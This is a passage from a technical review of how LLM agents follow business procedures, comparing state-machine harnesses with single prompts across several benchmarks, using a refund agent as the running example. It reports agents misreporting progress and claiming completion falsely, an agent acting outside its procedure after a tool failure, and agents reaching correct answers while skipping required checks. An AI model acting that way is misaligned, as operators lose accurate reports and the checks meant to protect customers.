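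Across all steps, more than 94 percent of the wrong answers from models without extended reasoning included an unnecessary input. A developer who relies on such an explanation could waste time on inputs that made no difference, such as the mistyped number in the kettle conversation.

But the scores probably understate the models' ability, because the prompt is inconsistent. Its definition covers the inputs needed to produce the same output and reach the same next state, while its final question and the answer key concern only the output. Suppose a state has four transitions that produce the same output but lead to four different states. The input matters under the definition because it determines the next state, but it doesn't matter at that step under the answer key. DeepSeek V3.2 without reasoning gave the transition's full condition on 73.9 percent of the steps where some input was necessary,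 which can be the right answer under the definition.

Holzer and colleagues describe the same confusion in a small test that presented a state machine as a story about a failing reactor. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got three of eight steps right. Its other five answers correctly identified what would have changed the next state, but the answer key listed what would have changed the output.

A developer who asks why the agent paid the refund should therefore specify whether the question is about the payment or the state the agent was in. If the shop has the machine as a table, a program can answer more reliably by rerunning the recorded inputs with one changed and checking whether the refund still happens.

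### Whether an agent can report its own progress

Many agent frameworks let the model tell the harness when to continue and when to stop, which requires the model to know how far along it is. Wang, Wang and Wu (2026), in *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, tested this in September 2026 by adding a rule to τ²-bench. Every message to the customer had to end with one of four tags:

- NEEDS_INFO while the agent is gathering information
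- READY when it is about to act but hasn't changed anything yet
- POST_OBS when it has changed something but the task isn't finished
- COMPLETED when nothing remains to be done

To find the correct tag, the researchers replayed the conversation up to that message in a fresh copy of the environment and read its state. This method can't distinguish NEEDS_INFO from READY, so they accepted either tag before the first change.

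Seven of the eleven models that did all the telecom tasks added a tag to at least 93 percent of their messages, while the other four rarely added one. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 were right more than 90 percent of the time before the first change and about 88 percent after completion, but only 5.8 to 11.5 percent of the time in between. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model, was right 100 percent of the time in between but only 48.1 percent after completion. Its figures come from a second scoring that removed the JSON wrapper from its replies, because the main scoring gave it zero throughout for using the wrapper. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash also did worst after completion.

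Some of these mistakes may come from the tags themselves. Two tags seem to apply when an agent has repaired one fault and is asking about the next, because it has changed something and is also gathering information. The runs in which every mid-task tag was wrong came mostly from tasks with several faults, and most wrong tags named a stage before the first change. The environment can also count a task as finished before the customer confirms that the problem is gone. The newer models tended to report an earlier stage until the customer gave some sign that it was gone, which could be sensible caution.

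Overlapping tags don't explain every misreported state. In one run, GPT-5.5 reported READY twice after it had already made a change, which the definition of READY rules out. It still completed the task, so an agent can evidently make the right moves while reporting the wrong state.

Wang and colleagues also built StageIF, a set of 12 scripted scenarios that let them choose where the agent had to report its stage. Six of the seven models in the main comparison reported significantly less reliably while the task was unfinished than after it was complete. The gap was largest for Qwen3.5-35B, which reported correctly at 97.9 percent of checkpoints after completion and at 1.2 percent when it was ready to act. When models failed in this test, they mostly left out the report or called the next tool instead. Reporting the wrong stage accounted for at most 13.6 percentage points of the failure rate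 at any checkpoint.

Adding the true stage to the prompt didn't generally close the gap. This would make sense if the main problem was failing to report, since a model can have the right stage and still leave out the tag. An agent that writes its own ledger of completed steps could fail the same way. A reminder at the end of the prompt helped by at most 9.3 points, while the significant gaps ranged from 29 to 89 points.

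A model's report of the task's state can also change when the state hasn't. When the researchers took away a tool that the agent needed and assigned the unfinished step to another system, false claims of completion rose from 6.2 to 64.4 percent across nine models. The models may have taken "completed" to mean that they had nothing left to do themselves.

Relying on such reports may make agents less successful. In a separate comparison, agents that had to signal completion with a marker had a task completion rate 13.0 points lower than agents whose run ended when they stopped calling tools. Of the runs that required a marker, 22.7 percent ended because the agent omitted it, and only 1.6 percent ended because the agent claimed completion too early. The two groups had different instructions, so the stopping rule may not explain the whole difference.

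Wang and colleagues recommend checking progress reports against the environment wherever possible. For the refund agent, the payment system's record of a transfer is better evidence than the agent's own statement that the conversation has reached PAID.

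## Programs that hold the state and choose the next prompt

A developer can store the state as a variable in the harness instead of relying on the agent to report its own progress. The harness then sends the model only the instructions for the current state, which is called stepwise delivery. Whole-prompt delivery puts the entire procedure in one prompt.

### The refund agent with its state in a program

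Each state needs a short prompt and a list of tools. These are the ones for VERIFY:

```text
PROMPT[VERIFY] = "The customer needs to give the email and postcode on the
                  account. Call check_identity once you have both."
TOOLS[VERIFY]  = [check_identity, request_person]
```

START has find_order instead of check_identity, and DECIDE has check_policy. The transition table is the same as before, and the main program is short:

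```text
state = START
show("What is your order number?")

while state is not PAID or HUMAN:
    wait for the customer's next message
    reply = model(PROMPT[state], TOOLS[state], conversation so far)

    if reply is a tool call:
        input = run(reply)                    # e.g. "identity confirmed"
        state, output = TABLE[state, input]
        perform(output)                       # question, refund or transfer
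    else:
        show(reply)                           # the state stays the same
```

Suppose a customer in VERIFY sends details that match the account.

1. The harness reads the stored state and sends the model the conversation with VERIFY's prompt and tools.
2. The model calls check_identity with the email and postcode.
3. The harness runs the check, which returns *identity confirmed*.
4. The harness looks up (VERIFY, identity confirmed) in the table, stores DECIDE and asks for the reason.
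5. When the customer replies, the harness sends the model DECIDE's prompt and tools.

The model never chooses the next state and has no refund tool. Only the harness can issue a refund, and only when it reaches the entry for (DECIDE, within policy), so no refund can go out before both checks have succeeded. The stored state also survives if the harness shortens a long conversation.

The program also settles all 15 blank cells. Twelve of them involve another state's check, which the model can no longer run because it doesn't have the tool. In the *anything else* column, the model answers freely and the state stays the same. That works well for a customer who asks how long refunds take, but badly for one in VERIFY who realises that they gave the wrong order number, because the program has no way back to START.

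### Who evaluates the guard

In this program, code evaluates each guard by reading a tool result. There are two other common arrangements.

| What evaluates the guard | Example in VERIFY | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Code that reads a tool result | check_identity returns *identity confirmed* | the model called the tool with the wrong details |
| Code that matches strings in the model's reply | the reply ends with "NEXT: DECIDE" | the model leaves the string out, or writes it too early |
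| A model asked to classify | "Has this customer shown that they placed the order?" | the model gives the wrong answer |

Many systems combine these, and none of them removes the ambiguity in what customers write. A database can settle whether an email belongs to an account, but not what the customer meant. Suppose check_policy takes a category such as *damaged*, *wrong item* or *changed mind*, and compares it with the order date. If a customer writes that the kettle "isn't really what I was expecting", the model has to pick a category before the code can run. If it picks *wrong item*, the check may return *within policy*, and the harness will pay without any sign that something went wrong.

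The ambiguity is now in the classifier, whatever turns a message into one of the machine's inputs. If the classifier chooses the wrong input, the program can still make the correct transition for that input, as happens in CLARITY, the medical assistant described earlier, when its classifier misses an emergency.

Keeping the ambiguity in one place still helps, because the shop can collect a few hundred real messages, label each with the right category and measure how often the model's choice matches the label. That is harder to do when the model has to interpret the message, keep track of the state and choose the action in a single reply.

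### Separating the workflow from the stored state

StateFlow (2024) generalizes the refund program. Wu and colleagues define it as a tuple ⟨S, s₀, F, δ, Γ, Ω⟩. S, s₀ and F are the states, the initial state and the final states. Γ is the set of possible messages, including prompts, model responses and tool results, and Γ* is the set of all lists of messages. Ω contains output functions ω: Γ* → Γ, which take the history so far and return one new message. An output function can call a model, run a tool or return a fixed text.

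The transition function is δ: S × Γ* → S. An ordinary machine would have the latest input as the second argument, but StateFlow has the whole history. There are infinitely many possible histories, so no table could list this function. The state also doesn't need to contain everything relevant about the past, because a rule can look back at any earlier message. The algorithm itself is simple:

1. Put the task in the history and set the state to s₀.
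2. Run the current state's output functions in order, adding each result to the history.
3. Apply δ to the state and the history to get the next state.
4. Stop if this is a final state or the number of transitions has reached a limit. Otherwise, go back to step 2.

Wu and colleagues tested StateFlow on 1,034 questions that a model had to answer by querying a SQL database. In the first state, Init, the harness lists the database's tables without asking the model. The model then looks at a table's columns in Observe, writes a query in Solve, and checks the result in Verify, where it can revise the query or submit the answer. The harness moves to Error after a database error message, to Verify after a successful query, and to Solve after the model successfully looks at a table's columns from any later state. Most guards are string matches on the latest command and its result, and the model mainly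 decides when to submit.

The main baseline was a ReAct prompt with four example solutions, at least two of which began with a guessed query that produced an error. Wu and colleagues also made a second baseline by rewriting the examples to start by listing the tables, as StateFlow does. Its prompt describes much the same workflow but leaves the model to keep track of its place. The costs are for the whole test.

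| Method | GPT-3.5 success | GPT-3.5 cost | GPT-4 success | GPT-4 cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 50.7% | $17.70 | 60.2% | $147 |
| ReAct, rewritten examples | 57.7% | $18.10 | 57.9% | $141 |
| StateFlow | 63.7% | $3.82 | 69.3% | $36 |

With GPT-3.5, StateFlow beat the original prompt by 13 points. The prompt with rewritten examples gained 7 of those points without any external state, so about half of the improvement came from a better workflow. With GPT-4, the rewritten examples didn't help, and StateFlow beat the prompt containing them by 11 points.

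Even the remaining gap doesn't cleanly measure the effect of external state, because StateFlow's prompts contain extra advice, such as an instruction in the Verify prompt to remove unrequested columns. The rewriting changed only the ReAct examples. A cleaner test would give both agents the same text and vary only how they receive it. JourneyBench, a customer support benchmark, comes close to this with its two agents.

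StateFlow's success also depended on which states the workflow included. With GPT-3.5, its success rate fell to 57.8 percent without the Observe state, almost the same as the rewritten prompt's, even though the harness still held the state. The rate fell to 58.8 percent without Error and to 62.3 percent without Verify.

Wu and colleagues also tried a version that adds each state's instructions to the conversation and leaves them there. It scored 60.8 percent with GPT-3.5 and 70.4 percent with GPT-4, so hiding the instructions for other states made little consistent difference. Having the harness choose the next instruction may have mattered more.

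The lower cost came mostly from shorter prompts. ReAct sent a 2,043-token prompt with every call, while StateFlow's longest instructions had about 400 tokens. Some of this saving came from using fewer examples, which doesn't require a state machine.

On ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, GPT-3.5 succeeded in 83.3 percent of attempts with StateFlow and 55.5 percent with ReAct. Splitting StateFlow's states further, so that finding an object and picking it up were separate, raised its success rate to 88.8 percent. These results all come from old models, and a late-2026 model may need much less help keeping track of where it has already looked.

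### Checking the order of labelled steps

A harness can also let the model write several steps at once and check their order afterwards. Crouse and colleagues did this in 2023 with a short logical formula. Their formula for ReAct looks like this, with the names written out:

```text
(next Question
      (until (next Thought Action ActionInput Observation)
             FinalThought)
      Answer)
```

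*Next* means the items must come in the order given, and *until* means the first item repeats until the second occurs. Both come from linear temporal logic, which software engineers use to describe how a program should behave over time. The framework compiles the formula into a state machine. The model labels each step, for example with "[Thought]" or "[Action]", and a monitor splits the text at these labels and uses them to track the machine's state.

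If a label is out of order, the monitor discards the text from that label on. It then adds the characters that all the permitted labels start with and asks the model to continue. For instance, if the next label must be "[Action]" or "[Action Input]", it adds "[Action". The monitor needs only the text, so it works with commercial models whose internals are inaccessible.

The monitor guarantees the order of the labels but not that the text after a label is correct. A refund agent could write "[Verify]" and then state that the details match without checking them. The framework partly solves this by letting a designer mark a state whose text must come from a tool. If the result of the identity check has to come from the shop's software, the model can't make it up.

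Every agent in Crouse and colleagues' experiments ran inside the framework, so the results don't show how much the monitor helps. The experiments used Llama 2 70B to compare ReAct with PASS, a new agent that carries out several searches together and summarises the results. On HotpotQA, which requires facts from several Wikipedia articles, PASS answered 34.7 percent of questions correctly and ReAct 28.7 percent. Without the summaries, PASS dropped to 25.7 percent, so its advantage came from the summaries rather than from the order of its steps.

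### Letting the model choose among the exits

When a guard is too vague for string matching, the harness can list the possible transitions and ask a model to choose one. *SHERPA* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) combines this with hierarchical state machines, in which states can contain other states. A transition from an outer state applies to every state inside it. In the refund agent, START, VERIFY and DECIDE could go inside a state called OPEN, and a single transition from OPEN to HUMAN would replace all three entries for *asks for a person*.

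At each step, SHERPA's harness works out which transitions are available by checking their guards, which can be logical expressions or calls to another model. If only one transition is available, the harness takes it automatically. Otherwise, a fixed rule or a model chooses. The model receives the current state, the available transitions and the recent history.

One of SHERPA's tasks was to answer questions about a scene, such as how many metal objects there would be without the spheres. A model first classifies the question. If it is a counting question, the model lists the matching objects and ordinary code counts them. The code always counts the list correctly, but the model can still misclassify the question or leave an object out.

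Chen and colleagues compared SHERPA with a single prompt on three tasks, using five models for each. SHERPA did better in 12 of the 15 comparisons. The largest average gain, 6.58 points of F1, was on choosing class names for a software design, a task for which experts have an established procedure. The single prompt didn't include that procedure, so much of the gain could come from the workflow, as it could in the comparison between StateFlow and the original ReAct prompt.

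Larger models benefited less. GPT-4o, the strongest OpenAI model in the test, did slightly worse with SHERPA on both programming and scene questions. Chen and colleagues developed their state machines using smaller models to save money, and suggest that this may have favoured those models.

*MarkovSim* (Lei, Chen and Zhang, October 2026) gives the model even more control. The system is built for engineering simulations, such as calculating the stress in a loaded part. The agent writes each step of the simulation in the GENERATION state, checks it in VERIFICATION and fixes it in REFINEMENT. To change state, it calls the `transition` tool with the next state's name, and the harness checks that the machine allows the move.

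This check doesn't evaluate the guard. A refund agent built the same way couldn't jump from START to PAID, but it could go from VERIFY to DECIDE without confirming the customer's identity, because that transition exists in the table. To prevent this, the shop would need to check the tool result separately.

MarkovSim uses its states mainly to keep the context short. Whenever the agent enters one of these three states afresh, the harness discards the conversation and builds a new prompt containing the current state, the plan for this step and an inventory of the simulation so far. Earlier attempts remain on disk, where the agent can read them. Lima and colleagues found that past steps helped in their Turing machine experiment, and this design could preserve some of that benefit without sending every past step on each call.

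Each new context began at about 11,000 tokens and stayed below 55,000, even in a run of 1,144 model calls. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system's answer was within 10 percent of the reference value in 16 of 18 runs on six problems. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, played the part of a human engineer and corrected the agent 27 times.

Lei and colleagues did not run a comparison without the state machine or without the shortened context, so the success rate doesn't show how much either helped. In one of the two failed runs, the agent reported a stress with the right magnitude but the wrong sign. The state machine had worked as designed, but none of the checks caught the mistake.

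### Asking a second model about the conversation

A second model can evaluate the guards while the first writes the replies to the user. *Codified Finite-state Machines for Role-playing* tracks fictional characters this way. A model reads a character's description once and writes a program with a function called get_next_state. A smaller model answers the function's guards, which are yes-or-no questions about the latest scene. The code chooses the next state from the answers, and a larger model writes what the character does.

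The test used 5,141 scenes from six stories, and a model scored each predicted action against the real plot. With GPT-4.1 playing the main characters, the codified version averaged 82.65 out of 100, compared with 81.23 when a model instead wrote each new state as a paragraph, following a description of the transitions. The codified version also used less compute, with about 30 forward passes per turn instead of 131. A forward pass is one run through a model's network, and producing a token takes one.

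The difference in score is small, but GPT-4.1 scored 80.39 even without a description of the character, which left little room for improvement. The study also tested a version of the program that does not store the state and starts every transition from the same one. The average score for all characters was 82.58 with this version, compared with 83.67 when the program stored the state.

Another version stores a probability for each state instead of picking one. If W_t contains a score for every possible transition, the new probabilities are P_{t+1} = softmax(W_t) · P_t, where softmax turns the scores into probabilities. This preserves uncertainty about an ambiguous scene, and with a small Llama model it scored slightly higher than the ordinary version, 63.32 against 62.77. A shop could store its uncertainty in the same way, but it would still have to decide whether to pay a refund, either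 by setting a threshold or by asking the customer another question.

PolicyGuide, from August 2026, applies the idea of a second model to customer service. Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *POLICYGUIDE*, had GPT-5.4 turn each policy in τ²-bench into a graph of steps and decisions, which they checked by hand against the policy. The system then goes through the same process whenever the user sends a message:

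1. The harness gives a second model the policy, the graph, the conversation and the stored position of each open request.
2. The second model starts at that position and moves along the graph until it finds a step whose condition isn't met.
3. The harness stores the new position, rejecting any step that isn't in the graph, and tells the agent what is missing.
4. The agent replies to the user or calls a tool.

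The second model may accept a fact only if a tool result confirms it, but it takes the user's choices and consent from the messages. The harness can also stop the agent from making a change too early, though only once per user message.

Kang and colleagues ran each task four times and counted it as a success only if all four runs passed. A GPT-5.4 agent's average success rate across airline, retail and telecom tasks rose from 42 to 62 percent. Telecom improved most, from 19 to 61 percent, probably because its policy contains long troubleshooting sequences. Retail hardly changed, rising from 59.6 to 61.4 percent.

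They also tested versions with parts of the system removed, using all 50 airline tasks and 40 tasks for each of the other two domains.

| Version | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 46.0% | 57.5% | 25.0% |
| Graph in the agent's own prompt | 48.0% | 35.0% | 32.5% |
| Second model with the policy but no graph | 52.0% | 57.5% | 35.0% |
| PolicyGuide | 62.0% | 72.5% | 67.5% |

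On telecom, combining the graph with a second model more than doubled the ordinary agent's score, and neither did so alone. PolicyGuide succeeded on 13 of the 19 telecom tasks that required a change to the user's account, while each of the other versions succeeded on only one. The retail scores are weaker evidence, because a 15-point gain on 40 tasks shrank to under 2 points on the full set of 114.

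The version with the graph in the agent's prompt resembles the rewritten ReAct prompt, since it contains the workflow without external state. But it also lacks the second model, the reminders and the ability to stop a change, so comparing it with PolicyGuide doesn't isolate the effect of stored state. PolicyGuide still uses long prompts because the second model receives the whole graph on every call, while the agent gets only one step at a time.

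Kang and colleagues also checked whether telecom agents took steps in the required order, such as diagnosing a fault before trying to fix it. With PolicyGuide, 56.2 percent of runs reached the right result and followed every ordering rule, compared with 17.5 percent for the ordinary agent. Two of the researchers had each written the rules from the policy, working independently, and then compared their versions.

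Of 18 failures examined in an audit, ten happened because the second model transferred the user to a human too early. In the other eight, the agent failed to transfer the user at a point when the second model wasn't due to run. The extra checks also cost about 40 cents per conversation, which could matter to a shop that mostly refunds inexpensive items.

The benefit may be smaller for agents that already follow the policy well. On the airline tasks, PolicyGuide raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score from 72 to 78 percent, and a simpler checker that looked only at proposed changes did equally well.

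### Fixed branches and prose in one language

Salesforce, which sells customer-management software, has built a similar division of labour into a programming language called Agent Script. *Intro to Agent Script Language Fundamentals* (Shrivastava, 2026) illustrates the motive with a prompt that tells a model to verify a customer before sharing order details but can't guarantee that the model will do so every time.

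The language has two kinds of instruction. According to Salesforce's *Agent Script Language Characteristics*, an arrow marks logic that runs as code every time, and a vertical bar marks text for the model. Part of the refund agent could look like this:

```text
instructions: ->
  if @variables.verified:
    | Ask why the customer wants a refund.
  else:
    | Ask for the email and postcode on the account.
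```

The platform runs the code before it calls the model, so the model receives only one of the two sentences. Salesforce's *Agent Script Flow of Control* gives a longer example about a late parcel. The code looks up the delivery date and inserts it into a sentence for the model. It then checks whether the parcel is late and, if so, adds an instruction to apologise, so the model doesn't have to work out whether an apology is due.

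According to Salesforce's *Agent Script Reference*, an agent consists of several topics, which the company has called subagents since April 2026. A transition from one topic to another discards the prompt that the platform has built so far. Topics resemble states, but the name of the last topic isn't enough to record progress between messages, because after a topic finishes, the customer's next message goes back to a starting topic, where the model typically chooses a topic again. The refund agent would need variables such as *verified*, and its real state would be the combination of their values.

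In a guide for software architects, Salesforce recommends writing decisions as code whenever possible. In its example of a bank transfer, code compares the amount with the limit, and the model explains the options if the amount is too high. Salesforce also warns developers never to let the model set a variable that controls access to an action. If the model could set *verified*, the shop would again depend on the model to judge whether the identity check had succeeded.

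According to the same guide, state transitions "never involve the LLM", which is true only in the sense that code carries out each transition. The model often chooses the transition, either when it classifies a message at the start or when the designer offers a transition as a tool. The guide itself lists eight points at which the platform calls a model.

Code can also introduce mistakes. Each topic has a before_reasoning block that runs on entry, after every tool call and after every new message. If a developer used it to email a security code, a customer could receive several codes while answering one question. Another block, after_reasoning, is meant for checks and transitions after the model has replied, but the platform skips it if an action's output goes straight to the customer. A refund agent that relied on this block to leave VERIFY could then stay there after the identity check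 succeeded. Salesforce suggests moving such logic to the start of the next topic.

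## The whole procedure in one prompt compared with one step at a time

Keeping the state in a program takes extra work, which is worthwhile only if agents follow a procedure badly when one prompt contains all of it and better when they receive one step at a time. Several benchmarks measure how well agents follow a whole procedure, and three experiments from 2026 compare whole-prompt and stepwise delivery. Their results differ on whether strong or weak models benefit.

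### Following a procedure from a single prompt

*AgentOrca* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025), since renamed *SOPBench*, tests whether agents make the checks that a rule requires before they act. To book a driving test, for example, a customer has to be at least 16 and have passed a knowledge test. Other services accept either of two conditions, such as a password or a social security number, or require the checks in a fixed order. The required conditions are met in some tasks but not in others, so the agent should sometimes refuse. A second copy of the system enforces the same rules in code and provides the correct result. A run passes only if the agent broke no rule, left the database in the correct state and made every required check before acting.

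In early 2025, GPT-4o passed 69 percent of the 663 tasks, and six other models passed 31 to 49 percent. The reasoning model o1 attempted only the healthcare tasks and passed 92 percent of them, compared with 74 percent for GPT-4o.

In *Compile, Then Page* (2026), Yu, Yin and colleagues ran newer models on SOPBench's banking tasks. With the official rules in the prompt, Qwen3.7-Plus passed 85.6 percent and DeepSeek V4 Flash passed 70.4 percent. These scores are less impressive than they look, because 86 of the 125 tasks call for a refusal. An agent that made the right checks and then refused every request would pass 69 percent. If anything, though, DeepSeek was worse at refusing than at acting. It passed 69 percent of the tasks in which it should refuse and 74 percent of those in which it should act.

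The procedures in SOPBench are fairly tidy. *SOP-Maze* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) uses 397 messier tasks, taken from requests that staff at Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, had sent to LLMs. The tasks cover 23 scenarios, including restaurant bookings and complaints, and their instructions average 5,040 tokens. The model has no tools. It reads a conversation, works through the procedure and fills in a structured answer, which scores 1 if correct, 0.2 if wrong but in the right format, and 0 otherwise.

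DeepSeek-V3.1 with reasoning had the highest average score of the 18 models, 46 out of 100, which includes points for formatting. It got 132 tasks right, or 33 percent. Claude Opus 4 with reasoning got 131 right and scored 44, so nearly all of the difference in their scores comes from formatting. Wide procedures, in which one step can lead to more than ten others, were harder than deep ones, which have long chains of steps. DeepSeek averaged 32 on wide procedures and 64 on deep ones.

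The scores are low partly because an answer has to be right in every detail. The 2026 version of *SOP-Maze*, published in the *Findings of ACL*, counts 3,422 subtasks, or nearly nine per task. If every task had nine parts and errors were independent, a model that got 88 or 89 percent of the parts right would complete only about a third of the tasks. Wang and colleagues also chose inputs that staff had found troublesome, so the benchmark doesn't show how often models fail on ordinary requests.

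For the three best models, the most common error was taking the wrong route through the procedure, closely followed by misreading the conversation. In deep procedures, models often skipped a step because they assumed its condition was already satisfied. In one conversation, a customer threatened to complain and then decided to "let it slide this time", but models still treated the conversation as a complaint. A program that stores the state could prevent skipped steps, but it would still need a model to notice that the customer had backed down.

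In *SOP-Bench*, Nandi, Datta and colleagues (2025) tested agents that also have to use tools. Experts wrote procedures for 12 kinds of business, and an LLM helped turn them into 2,411 tasks with simulated tools. Claude 4 Opus had the highest average score, 72.4 percent. It reported at least 99 percent of the tasks in every procedure as complete, including the ones it got wrong. Newer models didn't always do better. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, for example, averaged 63.3 percent with the same kind of agent.

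The number of branches doesn't explain which procedures were hard. Claude 4 Opus got 96 percent of tasks right on a procedure for detecting abuse of a referral scheme, which has 12 decision points, but 38 percent on one for annotating driving videos, which has two. The video procedure came with 26 tools, and when Nandi and colleagues removed the 20 that were unnecessary, Claude Sonnet 4.5's success rate rose from 20.8 to 37 percent. This supports giving the model one step at a time if the harness also limits the tools, as the refund program does when it gives the model only two tools in VERIFY.

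Most of these models are from 2024 and 2025, but newer ones still often fail to follow long policies. When Panavas and colleagues tested agents with company handbooks in July 2026, most frontier systems met every requirement in fewer than a quarter of their runs.

### When a tool fails or a detail is missing

*Beyond IVR* (Balaji, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) compared giving an agent the whole procedure in one prompt with giving it one step at a time. The comparison used JourneyBench, a set of 703 conversations about online shopping, loans and telecoms. An LLM drafted each procedure as a graph, which five call-centre workers had to approve unanimously. GPT-4o played the customers.

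One agent received the whole procedure as text, with a section for each step and if-then rules between the sections. The other received one step at a time, with only that step's tools. After each tool call, code compared the result with conditions such as `riskLevel == 'acceptable'` and, if it was time to move on, replaced the prompt and tools with those of the next step. The refund program uses essentially the same arrangement.

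The User Journey Coverage Score measures conformance very strictly. If T_act is the sequence of tool calls that the agent made and T_exp is the sequence that the procedure requires, the score for conversation k is

S_k = (number of correct parameter values) / (number of expected parameter values), if T_act = T_exp

S_k = 0, if any call is missing, extra or out of order

The overall score is the average of S_k over all conversations. Suppose the refund agent should call find_order with an order number, check_identity with an email and a postcode, and check_policy with a reason. An agent that makes these calls but gives the wrong reason gets three of the four values right and scores 0.75. An agent that gets all four values right but calls find_order twice scores 0, even though the second call does no harm.

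The tests covered three kinds of conversation for each procedure: those where everything worked, those where a tool returned an error, and those where the customer lacked a detail the agent needed. In the last two kinds, the correct sequence left out every call that depended on the missing information.

| Model | All works: whole | All works: stepwise | Tool fails: whole | Tool fails: stepwise | Detail missing: whole | Detail missing: stepwise |
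|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.871 | 0.873 | 0.511 | 0.857 | 0.309 | 0.530 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.720 | 0.718 | 0.326 | 0.816 | 0.263 | 0.414 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.234 | 0.504 | 0.285 | 0.776 | 0.240 | 0.453 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.237 | 0.311 | 0.264 | 0.345 | 0.256 | 0.332 |

When no tool failed, the two OpenAI models performed almost the same whether they received the whole procedure in one prompt or one step at a time. They could evidently follow the whole procedure about as well on their own as with code guiding them. When a tool failed, GPT-4o scored 0.511 with the whole procedure and 0.857 with one step at a time.

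One of the telecom conversations suggests why. The tool that verifies customers returned a server error, and the customer then asked whether there was an outage in the area. GPT-4o, which had the whole procedure in its prompt, checked for an outage, although the procedure allows this only after verification. GPT-4o-mini, which was given one step at a time, replied that it had no tool for this. It kept to the procedure mostly because the harness hadn't given it the outage tool, rather than through its own judgement.

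This also explains why, in the table, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku with separate steps did better when a tool failed than when everything worked. After a failure, the agent only has to stop, and the harness makes it hard to do anything else. A successful conversation requires several more correct calls. Balaji and colleagues didn't test an agent that had the whole procedure but only the current step's tools, so we can't tell from their results how much of the gain comes from shorter instructions and how much from fewer tools.

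The whole-procedure prompt may also have encouraged some of the errors. It requires the conditions of one section to hold before the agent moves to the next, but it also includes several instructions to proceed when the user requests it. A customer who asks about an outage has made such a request. On a more careful reading, both requirements apply, so GPT-4o probably did disobey, but a clearer prompt might have narrowed the gap.

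Missing details caused problems for both kinds of agent. Some of these failures came from GPT-4o, which played the customer. In one conversation, the agent asked for a payment method that wasn't in GPT-4o's instructions, and GPT-4o made one up. The agent then made a call that didn't match the answer key. Balaji and colleagues describe this problem but don't count how often it happened. Both kinds of agent also copied example values from tool descriptions. In one case, the customer gave a credit score of 720 and the agent used 700.

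On average, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.649 when given one step at a time, while GPT-4o scored 0.564 when given the whole procedure in one prompt. Balaji and colleagues present this as evidence that structure lets cheaper models match larger ones. But when nothing went wrong, GPT-4o led by 0.871 to 0.718. Which setup does better therefore depends on how often tools fail and customers lack details, and both happened much more often in this benchmark than most companies would tolerate.

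All four models were already old when the paper appeared in January 2026, and they are far weaker than those of late 2026. Balaji and colleagues also have a commercial interest in the result, because they work for Observe.AI, which uses the stepwise design to handle more than 6,000 calls a day for its clients. That interest is unlikely to explain the result, given how large the gap was when tools failed, but a newer model with the whole procedure in its prompt might respond better to errors.

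### Measuring whether an agent ran the procedure

Schabert and Peters (2026) provide newer evidence in *One Step at a Time*. In July and August 2026, they ran 15,475 trials on 13 of SOP-Bench's domains with four open-weight models. Ministral 3 8B is small, DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM 5 are large, and Kimi K2.5 was the strongest of the four.

In one condition, the system prompt contained the whole procedure. In the other, the model called a tool named run_sop, which returned one step at a time. The model carried out each step and reported the result before receiving the next. The tool ran over the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect models to outside software.

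This differs from JourneyBench because the server releases the steps in a fixed order, as the model reports them finished, and doesn't choose between branches. Its transition table would have a single column, *step reported*, and any other condition would have to go in the text of a step. Schabert and Peters leave for future work a server that uses tool results to pick the next step.

Their measures start from the tools that the agent used. If C is the set of tools it called and N is the set it was expected to call, then

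coverage = |C ∩ N| / |N|

A run is adherent if its coverage is at least 0.5. Three further measures follow from this:

- Adherence is the share of all runs that are adherent.
- Grounded success is the share of all runs that are both adherent and correct.
- Path consistency is the share of adherent runs that use the most common sequence of tools.

Adherence is much looser than JourneyBench's score. A refund agent that calls find_order and check_policy but never checks the customer's identity has a coverage of two thirds. If its decision happens to be correct, the run counts as a grounded success, even though the agent broke the most important rule. JourneyBench would score the same conversation 0. Coverage also ignores the order of the calls and whether the agent used their results. It can show that an agent largely ignored a procedure, but not that it followed the procedure.

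### Rewriting the procedure

Before the main experiment, Schabert and Peters rewrote SOP-Bench's procedures with the keywords MUST, SHOULD and MAY. DeepSeek V3.2's average success rate across 12 domains, with the whole procedure in the prompt, rose from 61 to 83 percent. This effect was larger than any average difference they found between giving the model the whole procedure at once and giving it one step at a time.

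The keywords themselves seem to have contributed little, since adding them alone made a negligible difference in early tests. The full rewriting also named the tool and parameters for each step, gave exact thresholds for decisions, which made guards testable, and covered unusual cases, which filled blank cells. Adding a list of tools at the end of the original text gained only 0.7 points, so the prompt needed to state which tool belonged to which step.

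Some of the improvement may come from corrections that Schabert and Peters made after pilot runs on the tasks they later used for evaluation. They fixed wrong tool names and faulty branches in four domains. A company testing its own procedures would make similar corrections, but it would want to measure the improvement on new cases.

Yu and colleagues saw a similar effect on SOPBench when a program rewrote the banking rules as code-like instructions. DeepSeek V4 Flash's success rate rose from 70.4 to 86.4 percent with the rules still in a single prompt. When they only added instructions for each check to the official text, the rate rose to 76.8 percent, an increase that could be due to chance. Putting each rule next to its check, in the order the agent needs them, seems to have helped more than the extra information. Four of the six models tested improved with the rewritten text, and the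 other two models' results did not change.

### Correct answers without the checks

A clearer procedure can also make it easier to guess the answer. With SOP-Bench's original text, 0.3 percent of DeepSeek V3.2's correct answers came from runs that didn't adhere to the procedure. With the rewritten text, the share rose to 5.1 percent.

The problem was much worse in Know Your Business, a procedure for verifying companies. With the whole procedure in the prompt, 31 to 49 percent of correct answers, depending on the model, came from runs that skipped most of the checks. Kimi K2.5 got 71 of the 90 tasks right, but only 37 of those runs were adherent. With separate steps, it got 54 right, all in adherent runs. Its ordinary accuracy fell clearly, but its grounded success rose.

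The company is probably right to prefer the lower score. An agent that approves a business without checking it may do well on a benchmark where the input reveals the answer, but the checks are meant to catch businesses whose applications are misleading.

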